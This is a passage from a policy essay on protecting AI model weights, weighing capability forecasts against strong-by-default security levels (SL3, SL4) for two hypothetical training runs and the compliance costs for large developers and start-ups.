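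Lowering protection later is easier than raising it. If tests find that Run B's student is weak at biology, the company can reduce its protection within days. If they find that Run A needs SL4 and the company has built only SL3, the adjustment will take as long as it takes to build SL4. The company should therefore use a forecast from the high end of the plausible range.

Protecting weights early also makes disagreements about tests matter less. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether the models of July 2026 had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research. If strong security had already been in place, a similar dispute would have been about whether Anthropic could relax it.

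A developer that wants to save money can still give a low forecast. An auditor could record each forecast before training and compare it with the measured result. If the developer predicted 5x for Run A and then measured 10.5x, the auditor could require it to double its next forecast.

### Strong protection by default

The most cautious combination gives a new model strong protection from the start and allows the developer to relax it only after tests show that the model doesn't need it. Heim and Koessler support letting developers relax protection, and they read the EU AI Act as allowing this for models that turn out to pose no systemic risk.

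This combination rightly requires the company to justify any reduction in weight security. Run A would get SL4 because it is forecast to be much more capable than any model the company has tested. Run B would get SL3, like the reference model, and its test results would give the company no reason to lower that.

But relaxing the protection may be nearly impossible. Heim and Koessler note that it is difficult to prove that a model lacks an ability. Run A's developer would have to show that the model can't give experts significant help with new weapons, using tests on which the best models may already score near the maximum. The developer could easily pay for SL4 for the whole life of a harmless model. That cost might still be worth paying, but a company should expect it rather than assume the default will be brief.

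Relaxing security too soon is also hard to undo, because once a developer copies the weights to less secure machines, somebody may steal them before a new post-training method reveals what the model can do. It would be sensible to keep the strong protection until the developer has tried its best post-training on the model, and longer if a major new method has just appeared.

The default also needs a scope, so that it doesn't require SL4 for every student project. If it covers only runs above 10^26 FLOP, it again misses Run B. A company that already has an SL3 model can avoid this by applying the default to everything it trains, at fairly low cost because the secure systems already exist. Run B's 31 hours of training would then take place on the same protected cluster the company uses for its other models.

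This doesn't work for a start-up that distils an equally good student from someone else's model and has no secure cluster. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, Run B costs about $5.6 million in computing, compared with $490 million for Run A. Building SL3 security from scratch could cost the start-up more than the training run. The most realistic way to comply would be to rent time in a data centre that already meets SL3. The start-up could move the model out once an open-weight model matched it in every dangerous skill.
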